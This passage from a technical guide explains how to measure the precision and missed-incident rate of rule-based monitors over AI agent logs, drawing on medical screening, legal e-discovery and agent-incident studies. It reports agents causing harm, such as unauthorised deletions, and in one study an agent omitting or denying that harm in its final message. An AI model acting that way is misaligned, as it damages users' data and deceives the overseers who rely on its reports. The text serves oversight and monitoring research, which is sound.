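Developers usually test detectors on collections with far more incidents than real logs contain, because a realistic collection would have too few for useful measurement. Erbacher mentions one security data set in which 40% of the records were attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, also uses one test set in which 432 of 1,017 tool outputs contain an injection and another in which 2,435 of 3,635 items do.

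A trigger with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV above 98% on either set, but its PPV would be 7.4% in a deployment where one trace in 1,000 contained an incident. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports how many injections each detector catches when it raises false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high in practice. If one output in 1,000 contained an injection, a detector that caught every injection would have a PPV of only about 9%.

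Adjusting for prevalence is not enough, because specificity can also change depending on which harmless traces the trigger encounters. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this for a detector of agents hijacked by an attacker, keeping the share of hijacked runs at 2% and varying the other 98%.

| Runs that were not hijacked | Precision |
|---|---|
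| Ordinary harmless runs only | 11.7% |
| A mixture with 27% difficult cases | 7.6% |
| Difficult cases only | 3.9% |

The detector looks much better by AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases. It scores 0.879, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it does not reflect the detector's ratio of about 12 false alarms to every true one in the mixed set.

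Axelsson also had doubts about the largest evaluation of intrusion detectors at the time, which the US defence research agency DARPA had sponsored. The evaluation used simulated network traffic, and Axelsson suspected that the organisers did not vary the harmless traffic between the training and test data. A detector could then seem to raise few false alarms because it had already seen that traffic. Tests of agent triggers can also make false alarms look rarer than they are. If a team tests a deletion trigger on benchmark tasks that never require the agent to clear out old files, it will miss the false alarms that routine clean-ups cause in deployment.

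*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends estimating the false-alarm rate from the deployment's own harmless traffic. Because the true base rate is rarely known, it also recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates. It suggests checking only the decisions where mistakes matter most, which raises the share of real attacks among the cases checked. For agents, a team might run a trigger only on traces in which the agent had permission to change production systems, but the team would miss incidents in other traces.

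Test runs are useful for learning which kinds of incident a trigger can detect, but its PPV in deployment has to be estimated from a random sample of deployment flags and updated as conditions change. In the running example, reviewers confirmed 29% of the sampled flags. If incidents became a tenth as common the next month and the trigger worked as before, it would flag about 35 incidents instead of 348 and still raise about 850 false alarms, so its PPV would fall to about 4%.

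## How is the number of missed incidents estimated?

PPV is calculated only from flagged traces, so the 29% in the running example would be the same whether the 38,800 unflagged traces contained no incidents or 3,000. To estimate the number of missed incidents, a team has to read some unflagged traces, as in the US primary-care study, or check whether the trigger flagged incidents known from another source.

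### Verification bias

If reviewers read only flagged traces, every incident they find is one the trigger caught, so the calculated sensitivity is 100% for any rule. Reading some unflagged traces as well helps only if the calculation accounts for the small fraction of them that reviewers read. Otherwise the estimate is still too high, an error known as verification bias.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate verification bias with an invented cancer screening programme. Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few with a normal scan do.

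| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Scaled up to all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But each patient biopsied after a normal scan represents ten patients, while each one biopsied after an abnormal scan represents only 1.3. After weighting the counts accordingly, the scan detected an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

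The imbalance is larger in the agent log. If reviewers read 200 of the 1,200 flagged traces and 300 of the 38,800 unflagged ones, each flagged trace they read represents six, and each unflagged trace represents about 129. If they find 58 incidents in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample, the raw counts give a sensitivity of 58 out of 59, or 98%, but the scaled-up counts give 348 out of 477, or 73%.

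Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major journals had this bias.

A weaker check on the unflagged records can also distort the result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lung in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the fact that no evidence of a clot appeared later. A team makes a similar substitution if it counts an unflagged trace as harmless because no user complained.

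### What 300 clean traces can show

Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 38,800 unflagged traces, chosen at random, and find no incidents. The best single estimate is that the trigger missed none, but a sample of that size could easily contain no incidents even if the unflagged traces included a few hundred.

The *rule of three* sets a limit. If a share p of the unflagged traces contain an incident, the chance of drawing n clean traces in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

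```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. With 300 traces, the limit is 1%, or 388 missed incidents. If the trigger missed that many and the flagged traces contained about 348 incidents, its sensitivity would be 348 out of 736, or 47%, while its NPV would still be 99%.

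Sensitivity could be even lower than 47%. The 348 is an estimate, and if the true number were 278, the low end of its interval, sensitivity could be 42%. The rule of three also gives a one-sided limit, whereas the two-sided exact interval, the kind used earlier for PPV, has a higher upper limit of about 1.2%, or 474 missed incidents.

A tighter bound requires many more reviews. The table assumes that every sampled trace is clean and that a review takes 20 minutes, the limit in the Global Trigger Tool manual.

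| Clean traces read | Upper limit on missed incidents | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 388 | 47% | 100 hours |
| 600 | 194 | 64% | 200 hours |
| 1,200 | 97 | 78% | 400 hours |
| 3,000 | 39 | 90% | 1,000 hours |
| 6,000 | 19 | 95% | 2,000 hours |

Estimating missed incidents is much easier when a trigger flags a large share of the records. Knoll and colleagues' diabetes trigger, which Dhamanti and colleagues review, flagged about half of 6,228 patients. Reviewers estimated zero missed cases among the 3,097 unflagged patients, with an interval from 0 to 319. That upper limit is not far below the 388 in the agent example. But the trigger had caught an estimated 2,787 cases, so its sensitivity was still at least about 90%. In the agent log, unflagged traces outnumber flagged ones by 32 to 1, so even a very low rate of misses among them can produce a large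 total.

A team that planned its staffing around the upper limit of 388 missed incidents could be preparing for hundreds that do not exist. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire when the numbers feed into later decisions. The paper recommends combining the sample with other evidence about the rate, such as earlier audits, and using the whole range of plausible values.

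Any limit on missed incidents also depends on how carefully reviewers read the logs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the search was. If the log omits tool results, a trace can appear free of incidents because the evidence is missing.

### When the sample contains a miss

Finding one incident among the 300 traces would raise the estimate of missed incidents from zero to 129, with an upper limit of about 610, and lower the estimated sensitivity from 100% to 73%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their screening example. The corrected sensitivity is 100% if none of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans has cancer, 87% if one does, and 77% if two do.

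In published research too, a corrected sensitivity can depend heavily on a single missed case. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have reduced it to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study with 32 missed cases had a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

A stable estimate therefore needs a few dozen known misses, and reviewers must read many randomly chosen traces to find that many. If the agent trigger had missed 87 incidents, giving it a sensitivity of 80%, they would have to read about 13,400 unflagged traces to find 30 of them.

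There is no agreed sample size. Dubois and colleagues list it as an open question and chose 25% of the dataset for their refusal scanner. A percentage is a poor guide for rare incidents because the rule of three depends on the number of traces read. A quarter of a 1,000-trace log is 250 traces, and if none of them contains an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is about 1.2%.

### Elusion testing in legal document review

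Lawyers face the same problem when they search for documents to hand over in a lawsuit. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, describe the task as finding the documents in a collection that meet criteria typically set by the other side. Reviewers may use a keyword search or software that learns from their decisions, but both methods leave many documents unread.

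An *elusion test* takes a random sample from that pile. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for a widely used review program, describes it as the "error rate of the discard pile". For triggers, the equivalent is 1 minus the NPV.

In legal document review, the closest equivalent of a fixed trigger is a keyword search. Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022), a paper from a document-review company, quotes courts that encouraged random sampling of the discarded documents after keyword searches too. In a 2008 case, a US court held that a party must be prepared to explain its search method and show that it used the method properly.

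*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers read 1,078 discarded documents and find three relevant ones. This puts the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, between 0.06% and 0.81%, so the search missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents. Since it found about 4,000, its recall (sensitivity) is between 83% and 99%.

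The same sample would be less reassuring in the agent log. Finding three incidents in 1,078 unflagged traces would imply about 23 to 314 missed incidents in total. Because the flagged traces contain only 348 incidents, sensitivity could range from 53% to 94%.

A low elusion rate, like a high NPV, can occur alongside poor sensitivity. At an elusion rate of 0.5%, the agent trigger would miss 194 incidents, more than a third of the total. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends a test that samples all documents and reports both recall and elusion.

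Rare documents remain hard to find when reviewers sample the whole collection. Bill Dimm, writing about legal search, shows that calculating recall (also called sensitivity) from the missed documents takes as much reviewing as measuring it directly, for the same certainty. To measure it directly in the agent log, reviewers would draw traces at random from all 40,000 and check what share of the incidents they found had been flagged. At about nine incidents per 1,000 traces, they would have to read roughly 11,500 traces to find 100 incidents.

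Fixing the size of a random sample in advance avoids a problem with reading until incidents stop turning up, which is that the rule for when to stop may lack a valid statistical guarantee. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found this problem in most stopping rules for a common kind of software-assisted legal review.

### Reading more where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more missed incidents in the same time by sampling risky traces at a higher rate. Suppose the agent had permission to change production systems in 3,800 of the unflagged traces but not in the other 35,000.

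| Unflagged traces | Total | Read | Incidents found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could change production systems | 3,800 | 400 | 8 | 76 |
| Could not | 35,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The team has to weight the results, as it would with equal samples from two triggers. Each incident in the first group represents 9.5 traces, so the team estimates 76 misses and a sensitivity of 82%.

This weighting requires every trace to have a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the team read nothing from the low-risk group, it would be assuming that the group contains no incidents. The 200 traces it did read only limit the rate there to 1.5%, or 525 incidents, and a single incident among them would have added 175 to the estimate. Concentrating on risky traces is therefore a good way to learn what the trigger misses, but the total remains uncertain unless the team has other evidence that the low-risk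 group is nearly free of incidents.

The groups can change during the review. *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) proposes a method that adjusts documents' chances of selection as the review goes on. The method corrects for these adjustments, so its estimate of how many relevant documents are left unread remains unbiased.

### A broader trigger, read in full

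Another approach is to write a second, much looser rule and read everything it flags. For the deletion trigger, the looser rule might flag every trace in which any file disappeared from the file server. Suppose it flags the same 1,200 traces as the deletion trigger plus 1,200 more, and reviewers find 52 incidents in the additional traces. The deletion trigger has then caught about 348 of 400 known incidents, or 87%.

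The 87% figure is correct only if the loose rule catches every incident. The calculation leaves out any incident that both rules miss, so 87% is best read as an upper limit, subject to sampling error in the 348. The check is most informative if the two rules use different records. If both search only shell commands, both will miss a deletion made from inside a Python script, however loose the second rule is. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining 37,600 traces would test whether the loose rule misses incidents.

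### Reports from users and staff

Users and staff notice some incidents without the trigger. Suppose they reported 70 incidents in the month, and the trigger had flagged 58 of them. This suggests a sensitivity of 58 out of 70, or 83%.

The same numbers give an estimate of the total through *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. For incidents, the formula is:

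```
total = (found by the trigger × found by reports) / found by both
      = (348 × 70) / 58
      = 420
```

The trigger would then have missed 72 incidents, 12 that users reported and 60 that nobody noticed. The method takes little work because the team only has to confirm the 70 reports and check which of those traces the trigger flagged.

The estimate works only if both sources cover the same log and use the same definition of an incident, the team can match each report to its trace, and the two sources are independent. Independence is the hardest condition to meet because some incidents, such as a deleted database, are easy both for a rule to detect and for the people who needed the data to notice. The next table shows what might have produced the numbers above.

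| Incidents | True number | Flagged | Reported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 180 | 60 | 54 |
| Quiet | 400 | 168 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 600 | 348 | 70 | 58 |

There were actually 600 incidents, so the trigger's sensitivity was 58%. The reports gave an estimate of 83% because most of them concerned obvious incidents, which the trigger also catches best. The Wilson interval for 58 out of 70 runs from 72% to 90% and misses the true value because it accounts only for sampling error.

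Applying the formula to each group separately gives 200 obvious incidents and 420 quiet ones, which is much closer to the truth. But the estimate for quiet incidents depends on an overlap of only four incidents, and the formula can't produce an estimate for a group that nobody reports.

Dependence can instead make the estimated total too high. This happens if users mostly report wrong figures while the trigger catches deletions, because the overlap will be small. The team should exclude reports that staff made only because the trigger had alerted them.

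People choose what to report, so the number of reports alone doesn't measure how often incidents happen. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise against using rates of voluntary reports to classify how common a side effect is.

### Planted and replayed incidents

A team can also test the trigger on a known number of planted incidents, such as the trial deletions on a test machine. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested one of their own automated checks this way in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They planted 80 sentences that the check was supposed to reject, and it caught 66, or 83%.

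An estimate from planted incidents applies to real incidents only if the two are similar. Rule writers tend to plant the kinds of incident they had in mind when writing the rule, so someone who has not seen the rule should design the test. The planted runs should also pass through the ordinary logging system, because a hand-typed trace will not reveal that the system cuts off long commands.

Replays are based on real incidents. A team can rerun the recorded commands, as the Squidbrake project did with 12 incidents to test its rules, or give a model the same task and let it choose its actions again. Rerunning the commands tests whether a rule recognises one known sequence. If the model attempts the task again, it may cause the same harm through different actions, which is a harder test, or cause no harm.

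### ROGUE-AI as a source of known incidents

The largest collection of new runs is ROGUE-AI, which Wang and colleagues built from public reports. They gathered 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and verified 244. Of these, 199 qualified because the harm came from an action the agent chose and the incident could be replicated without training a model.

The researchers sorted the 199 incidents into 38 classes by setting and cause. They used a fixed rule to select from each class the one or two incidents with the strongest evidence, and later added others. They produced 108 replications of 96 incidents, covering all 38 classes. Nearly all the replications have at least one control, a version of the same task designed to leave out the hazard identified as the cause in the incident report.

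A team can test its trigger on the collection's released session logs, which include harmful sessions and very similar harmless ones. A program checks the files, accounts and messages at the end of each run to determine whether harm occurred. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the controls. Forty-eight of the replications involve no attacker, so the collection also covers agents' own mistakes.

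The logs can also be used to test whether a rule relies too much on what the agent reports. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

However, the share of harmful ROGUE-AI sessions that a trigger flags does not measure its sensitivity in a deployment. Like the Agent Incident Registry, the collection contains only publicised incidents, so quiet errors are probably rare in it. The selection rule also gives small classes extra weight because it took at least one incident from every class, although one class contains 27 of the 199 incidents and 14 classes contain one each. Reweighting by class would restore the mix of public reports, but not the mix in a company's own log.

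The sessions are also simpler than many real ones. They use synthetic data and a single agent program, and their median length ranges from 3 to 12 turns, depending on the model. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their written records, only six gave the same result as the first replication on whether the harm recurred, so the traces depend partly on which model built the replication.

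The program's labels record harm that happened, whereas the definition used for the deletion trigger also includes attempts. A session labelled harmless may therefore contain a failed deletion, and flagging it would be correct. A team would have to relabel such sessions before counting false alarms.

Finally, there are fewer independent cases than sessions. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and repeated runs of one replication may differ little. For the deletion trigger, the most relevant group has 19 replications of destructive actions. Even if all 19 produced harm and were a random sample of such incidents, a trigger that flagged every one could still miss up to about 15% of such incidents overall.

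A team can therefore use ROGUE-AI as a set of known positives to find which incidents its rules miss and to retest the rules after revising them. Like the trial deletions, ROGUE-AI does not show how often each kind of incident occurs in the team's own log, so the team still needs a sample of unflagged traces.

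## How far can the reviewers' verdicts be trusted?

The PPV of 29% in the running example means only that reviewers confirmed 58 of the 200 flagged traces they read. Stricter reviewers might have confirmed 40 of the same traces and more lenient ones 75, with no change in the trigger. The confidence interval does not account for these differences between reviewers.

### A form with specific questions

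Physicians often disagree about whether a record contains a diagnostic error. In Singh's Veterans Affairs study, the reviewers reached only fair agreement despite extensive training, so the team developed a more detailed form, the Safer Dx Instrument. Reviewers use a six-point scale to rate 11 statements, such as that clinicians did not act on alarm symptoms or misinterpreted a test result. In a twelfth item, they rate whether there was an error overall. The scale lets reviewers express doubt, and the researchers counted ratings of 1 to 3 on the last item as an error.

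*Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* tested the form on 389 records from the earlier study. At least two physicians had already judged each record, finding an error in 129 and none in 260. Another physician, who did not know those verdicts, then reviewed all 389 with the form. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Earlier verdict: error | Earlier verdict: no error | Total |
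|---|---|---|---|
| Form: error | 91 | 26 | 117 |
| Form: no error | 38 | 234 | 272 |
| Total | 129 | 260 | 389 |

The physician with the form had a sensitivity of 71%, a specificity of 90%, a positive predictive value of 78% and a negative predictive value of 86%, measured against the earlier verdicts. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 84% of the records.

This is a respectable result for one reader, but the earlier verdicts may be wrong in some of the 64 disputed records. A second physician read 30 of the records, agreeing with the first on 25 and with the earlier verdicts on 22. The study also had no group of physicians working without the form, so it doesn't show how much the form helped.

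A form for the deletion trigger could have four questions: Was the target outside the task folder? Had the user approved that deletion beforehand? Had the agent created the file in the same run? Did the deletion succeed? When two reviewers disagree, the team can then see which questions they answered differently.

Verdicts sometimes differ because a reviewer has misread the definition. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human reviewer and a language-model judge disagreed about a run because the reviewer had ignored edits that seemed unimportant, although the written definition covered any editing, creating or deleting of files. The reviewer could also answer "can't tell", and did so in two of the ten runs sampled for a different behaviour because the transcript held too little evidence. Without that option, reviewers have to guess, and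 their guesses can't be distinguished from their other verdicts.

### Second readers and blinding

The usual safeguard is to have two people read each trace separately and a third settle any disagreements (adjudication). A team with little time can do this for part of the sample. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a second annotator labelled 30% of the runs from three computer-use agents, and a third resolved the differences. The team should keep the original verdicts, because the adjudicated ones don't show how often reviewers disagreed.

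Two reviewers who start from the same suggested label are not fully independent. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed coding run, and two people checked the draft against the full record. Their agreement was high, but some of it may have come from the draft. Similarly, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which pulls reviewers towards that verdict.

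Reviewers who read only flagged traces know that a trigger flagged each one. To hide which traces were flagged, a team can shuffle the 200 flagged and 300 unflagged traces from the earlier samples into one list and remove the marks that show which line matched. Shuffling also protects the estimate of missed incidents, since reviewers may skim a trace if they know it wasn't flagged.

### High agreement with a low kappa

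*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, read the same 100 traces.

| | B: incident | B: no incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: incident | 1 | 3 | 4 |
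| A: no incident | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 94 of the 100 traces. But if each had picked four traces at random, they would have agreed on about 92.3% (0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96). Kappa is therefore (0.940 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. If each reviewer had found incidents in half of the traces, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one answer is rare. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses an alternative called Gwet's AC1, and *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) adds a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence. For the table above, AC1 would be 0.94 and the adjusted kappa 0.88. Both figures are high even though the reviewers agreed on only one of the seven traces that at least one of them reported as an incident. For a team looking for rare incidents, the low kappa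 is the better warning, and the four counts are more informative than any single figure.

Raw agreement percentages need the same caution. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people agreed on 86.8% of their decisions about which of 17 kinds of error occurred in 42 agent runs. If most kinds of error were absent from most runs, much of that agreement was that an error had not occurred.

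### What people agree on when they read agent traces

People agree well on whether an agent finished its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, two annotators gave the same answer for 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. They could see the task instruction, written rules for judging the task, every action and the screenshots.

Reviewers also agree fairly well on whether a specific criticism is right. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had language-model judges criticise individual steps of customer-service and coding agents, then asked three experienced data scientists to assess the criticisms. On the 15 runs that all three read, their agreement was about 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two reviewers. A single reviewer assessed each remaining run, taking 20 to 30 minutes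 per run.

| Verdict on the judge's criticism | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right step, right explanation | 555 | 49% |
| Right step, poor explanation | 289 | 26% |
| Should not have flagged the step | 287 | 25% |
| Total | 1,131 | 100% |

The judges' PPV is 49% if both the step they flag and their explanation must be right, and 75% if only the step must be. The 75% is the fairer comparison for a fixed rule, which gives no explanation. However, the three annotators saw each criticism before they assessed it, which may have biased them all in the same direction. They also read only runs in which a judge had flagged something, so their verdicts can't be used to estimate what the judges missed.

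Agreement is much weaker on where a run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), one person and Claude Opus 5.5 each looked for the first mistake in 30 failed coding runs, which were mixed with 10 successful ones, without knowing the outcomes. They gave the same answer on 15 of the 30, but the study did not measure agreement between people. Some of the 15 matches were probably runs in which both found no mistake, because the paper counts only 12 runs in which they chose the same step or adjacent ones.

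Shen and colleagues also tested the human labels by restarting the agent many times from just before and just after a labelled step and counting how often it went on to succeed. At five of the ten human-labelled steps they tested, the chance of success did not fall. A reader tends to notice the step where an error becomes visible, which may come well after the decision that caused it. Two reviewers could therefore agree on a step and both be wrong about the cause.

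Questions that call for a broad judgement are harder still. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same instructions to mark which of 56 agent actions called for an intervention. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, but no action was marked by all three. Kappa for the three pairs of annotators was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18, the last worse than chance. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged whether data analyses by agents contained major errors, and their agreement was low, with an average AC1 of 0.30. In an audit described in the next section, annotators also disagreed over whether agents had verified a result.

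These studies use different measures and small samples, so their figures don't give an exact ranking. They do suggest that reviewers will give more consistent verdicts on whether an agent deleted a file outside its folder without approval than on whether it acted carelessly. Reviewers can usually settle the first question without working out why the agent did it.

### How reviewer errors change the estimate

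If a team knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can adjust the estimate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways a reviewer can come to report an incident, which are recognising a real one and mistaking a harmless trace for one:

```
observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

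true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Sensitivity and specificity here measure the reviewers' accuracy, not the trigger's. If the team's reviewers match the physician who tested the Safer Dx Instrument, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 90%, the corrected PPV is (0.29 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.71 + 0.90 − 1), or 31%.

The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Among the 200 flagged traces, about 62 would contain real incidents. The reviewers would have confirmed 44 of these, rejected the other 18, and wrongly confirmed 14 harmless traces, which gives the observed 58 confirmations but means 32 individual verdicts would be wrong. With these error rates, reviewers overstate the PPV when the true value is below about 26% and understate it when it is higher.

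The result is sensitive to the assumed specificity. The next table keeps the reviewers' sensitivity at 71%.

| Reviewers' specificity | Corrected PPV | Incidents among 1,200 flagged traces |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 212 |
| 90% | 31% | 374 |
| 95% | 36% | 436 |

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates. With rates measured on 129 records with errors and 260 without, Edwards and colleagues' variance formula gives an interval of about 19% to 43%, nearly twice as wide as the original 23% to 36%. This wider interval is also approximate, since *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval is known to perform poorly.

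A few validation records can strongly affect the result. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. That single false positive is the main reason the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

The same error rates can't apply to the unflagged traces. Reviewers with a specificity of 90% would have reported about 30 false incidents among 300 harmless traces, but in the earlier example they reported one. The formula then gives a negative share, so the assumed rates don't fit the data. Reviewers presumably make fewer false reports when a trace contains nothing suspicious, so a team should estimate the reviewers' error rates separately for flagged and unflagged traces. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy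 Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly recommends measuring labelling errors on records drawn in the same way as the main sample.

Even small error rates matter when the estimate covers 38,800 unflagged traces. If reviewers wrongly reported one harmless trace in 500, they would add about 78 false incidents to the estimate. If they reported none in the sample of 300 but recognised only 71% of real incidents, the upper limit on missed incidents would rise from 388 to about 546. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that no correction can turn a report of zero into a count, after an automated judge reported no defects where human review had confirmed 23.

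To measure reviewers' error rates, a team needs traces already known to be harmful or harmless. It could mix ROGUE-AI sessions of both kinds into the traces under review without telling the reviewers. If those sessions are easier to judge than the team's own traces, the measured error rates will be too low. Checking whether two reviewers agree can't replace this test, because both may make the same mistake.

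### What a reviewer needs to see

Some wrong verdicts come from missing evidence rather than poor judgement. A reviewer of the deletion trigger needs four kinds of information.

| Information | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Instructions, including later messages | Whether the user asked for or approved the deletion |
| Permissions at the time | Whether the agent or the user had authority over that folder |
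| Steps before and after the deletion | Whether the agent had created the file, made a backup or later restored it |
| Outcome, including the state of the file system | Whether the file is gone |

Reviewers can rarely reach a sound verdict from the matched command and a few lines around it. Pisupati and colleagues gave their annotators the whole run, including steps after the one being judged, although the language-model judges had seen only the earlier steps. The physician who tested the Safer Dx Instrument could read up to a year of records after the visit.

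Knowing the outcome can also bias a reviewer, since an unauthorised deletion looks worse if it destroyed something valuable. One solution is to show reviewers the outcome only after they have recorded whether the agent had permission, and then have them decide whether harm occurred. If the log doesn't show whether the deletion succeeded, they can still confirm an unauthorised attempt, but should answer "can't tell" on harm.

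## What happened when fixed rules were run on agent traces?

Researchers have run fixed rules over thousands of agent traces, but humans have rarely checked the flags. As of October 2026, no organisation appears to have published a PPV for fixed triggers on the logs of agents in everyday use. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks, and most of the rules tested there flag clumsy work, such as repeated searches, rather than harm.

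Some rules use only structured events, such as the name and arguments of a tool call. Others search the text the agent wrote, and a few do both.

### A calculator with planted errors

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka carried out the most detailed audit of such rules in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They had agents solve school-level arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. When the result was a whole number, the error might put it off by one or two, or swap two neighbouring digits. The prompt told the agents to use the calculator but did not mention the errors. In a pilot, six models attempted 30 problems each. In the main run, eight models attempted each of 500 problems twice, giving up to 1,000 traces per model.

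The researchers then applied five rules to the traces.

| Rule | Criterion | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The number after the last "FINAL ANSWER:" matches the known answer | Text in a required format |
| Verification | The agent sends the calculator an expression that it already sent in an earlier step. Without a repeat, a phrase such as "double-check" earns only the label "claimed" | Tool calls, and text for the weaker label |
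| Fault impact | In the 30 steps after a wrong result, the wrong value reaches the answer or appears without the true one ("used"), the true value appears ("replaced"), or neither does ("inconclusive") | Tool calls and text |
| Fault relevance | The fault-impact rule links either value to a later calculation or the final answer | Tool calls and text |
| Quiet replacement | The true value replaced the wrong one, the agent never repeated the call, and none of 19 phrases for noticing an error appears in its next two thoughts | Tool calls and text |

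Four of the five rules need the correct answer or the result the tool should have returned, which ordinary logs don't contain. The researchers had this information because they had planted the errors. Only the verification rule could run unchanged on a working agent's logs.

### Rules that read tool calls

One of the researchers compared the verification rule with their own reading of 81 pilot traces. They agreed on 67, or 83%, but kappa was only 0.29, because most of the agreement was that no verification had occurred. The reviewer found genuine verification in six traces. The rule wrongly credited a check in 12 traces and missed one in two, which gives these four cells:

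| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: verified | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Rule: not verified | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

Only 4 of the rule's 16 positive labels were correct, a positive predictive value of 25% (exact 95% confidence interval 7% to 52%). Its sensitivity was 67% (4 of 6), which is even less certain.

All 12 false positives occurred because the rule treats any repeated calculator call as a check. Some agents were stuck in a loop. Others used the same expression twice within one step, or repeated a call and then used a different value without acknowledging the error. Loops were probably the main cause of the 14 disagreements. Ten of them involved Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model that looped the most, which sometimes called the calculator more than a hundred times in a run. For three other models, the rule and the reviewer agreed on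 all 40 traces. The PPV of a rule can therefore depend heavily on which model produced the log.

Verification is good behaviour, so a team would be more likely to reverse this rule to flag runs in which the agent never checked its work. On these traces, the reversed rule would have flagged 65 runs, 63 of them correctly, for a PPV of 97%. But 93% of the traces contained no verification, so flagging runs at random would have been right almost as often. The reversed rule would also have missed the looping runs, which a reviewer would probably want to see first.

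The 81 traces were not a random sample, and the reviewer could see the automatic labels. Two more annotators therefore read 40 randomly chosen pilot traces without seeing any labels. The verification rule agreed with one annotator on 31 traces (kappa 0.28) and with the other on 27 (kappa −0.18). The two annotators agreed on only 30 (kappa 0.29). A rule can't score well against all annotators if they disagree about what counts as verification.

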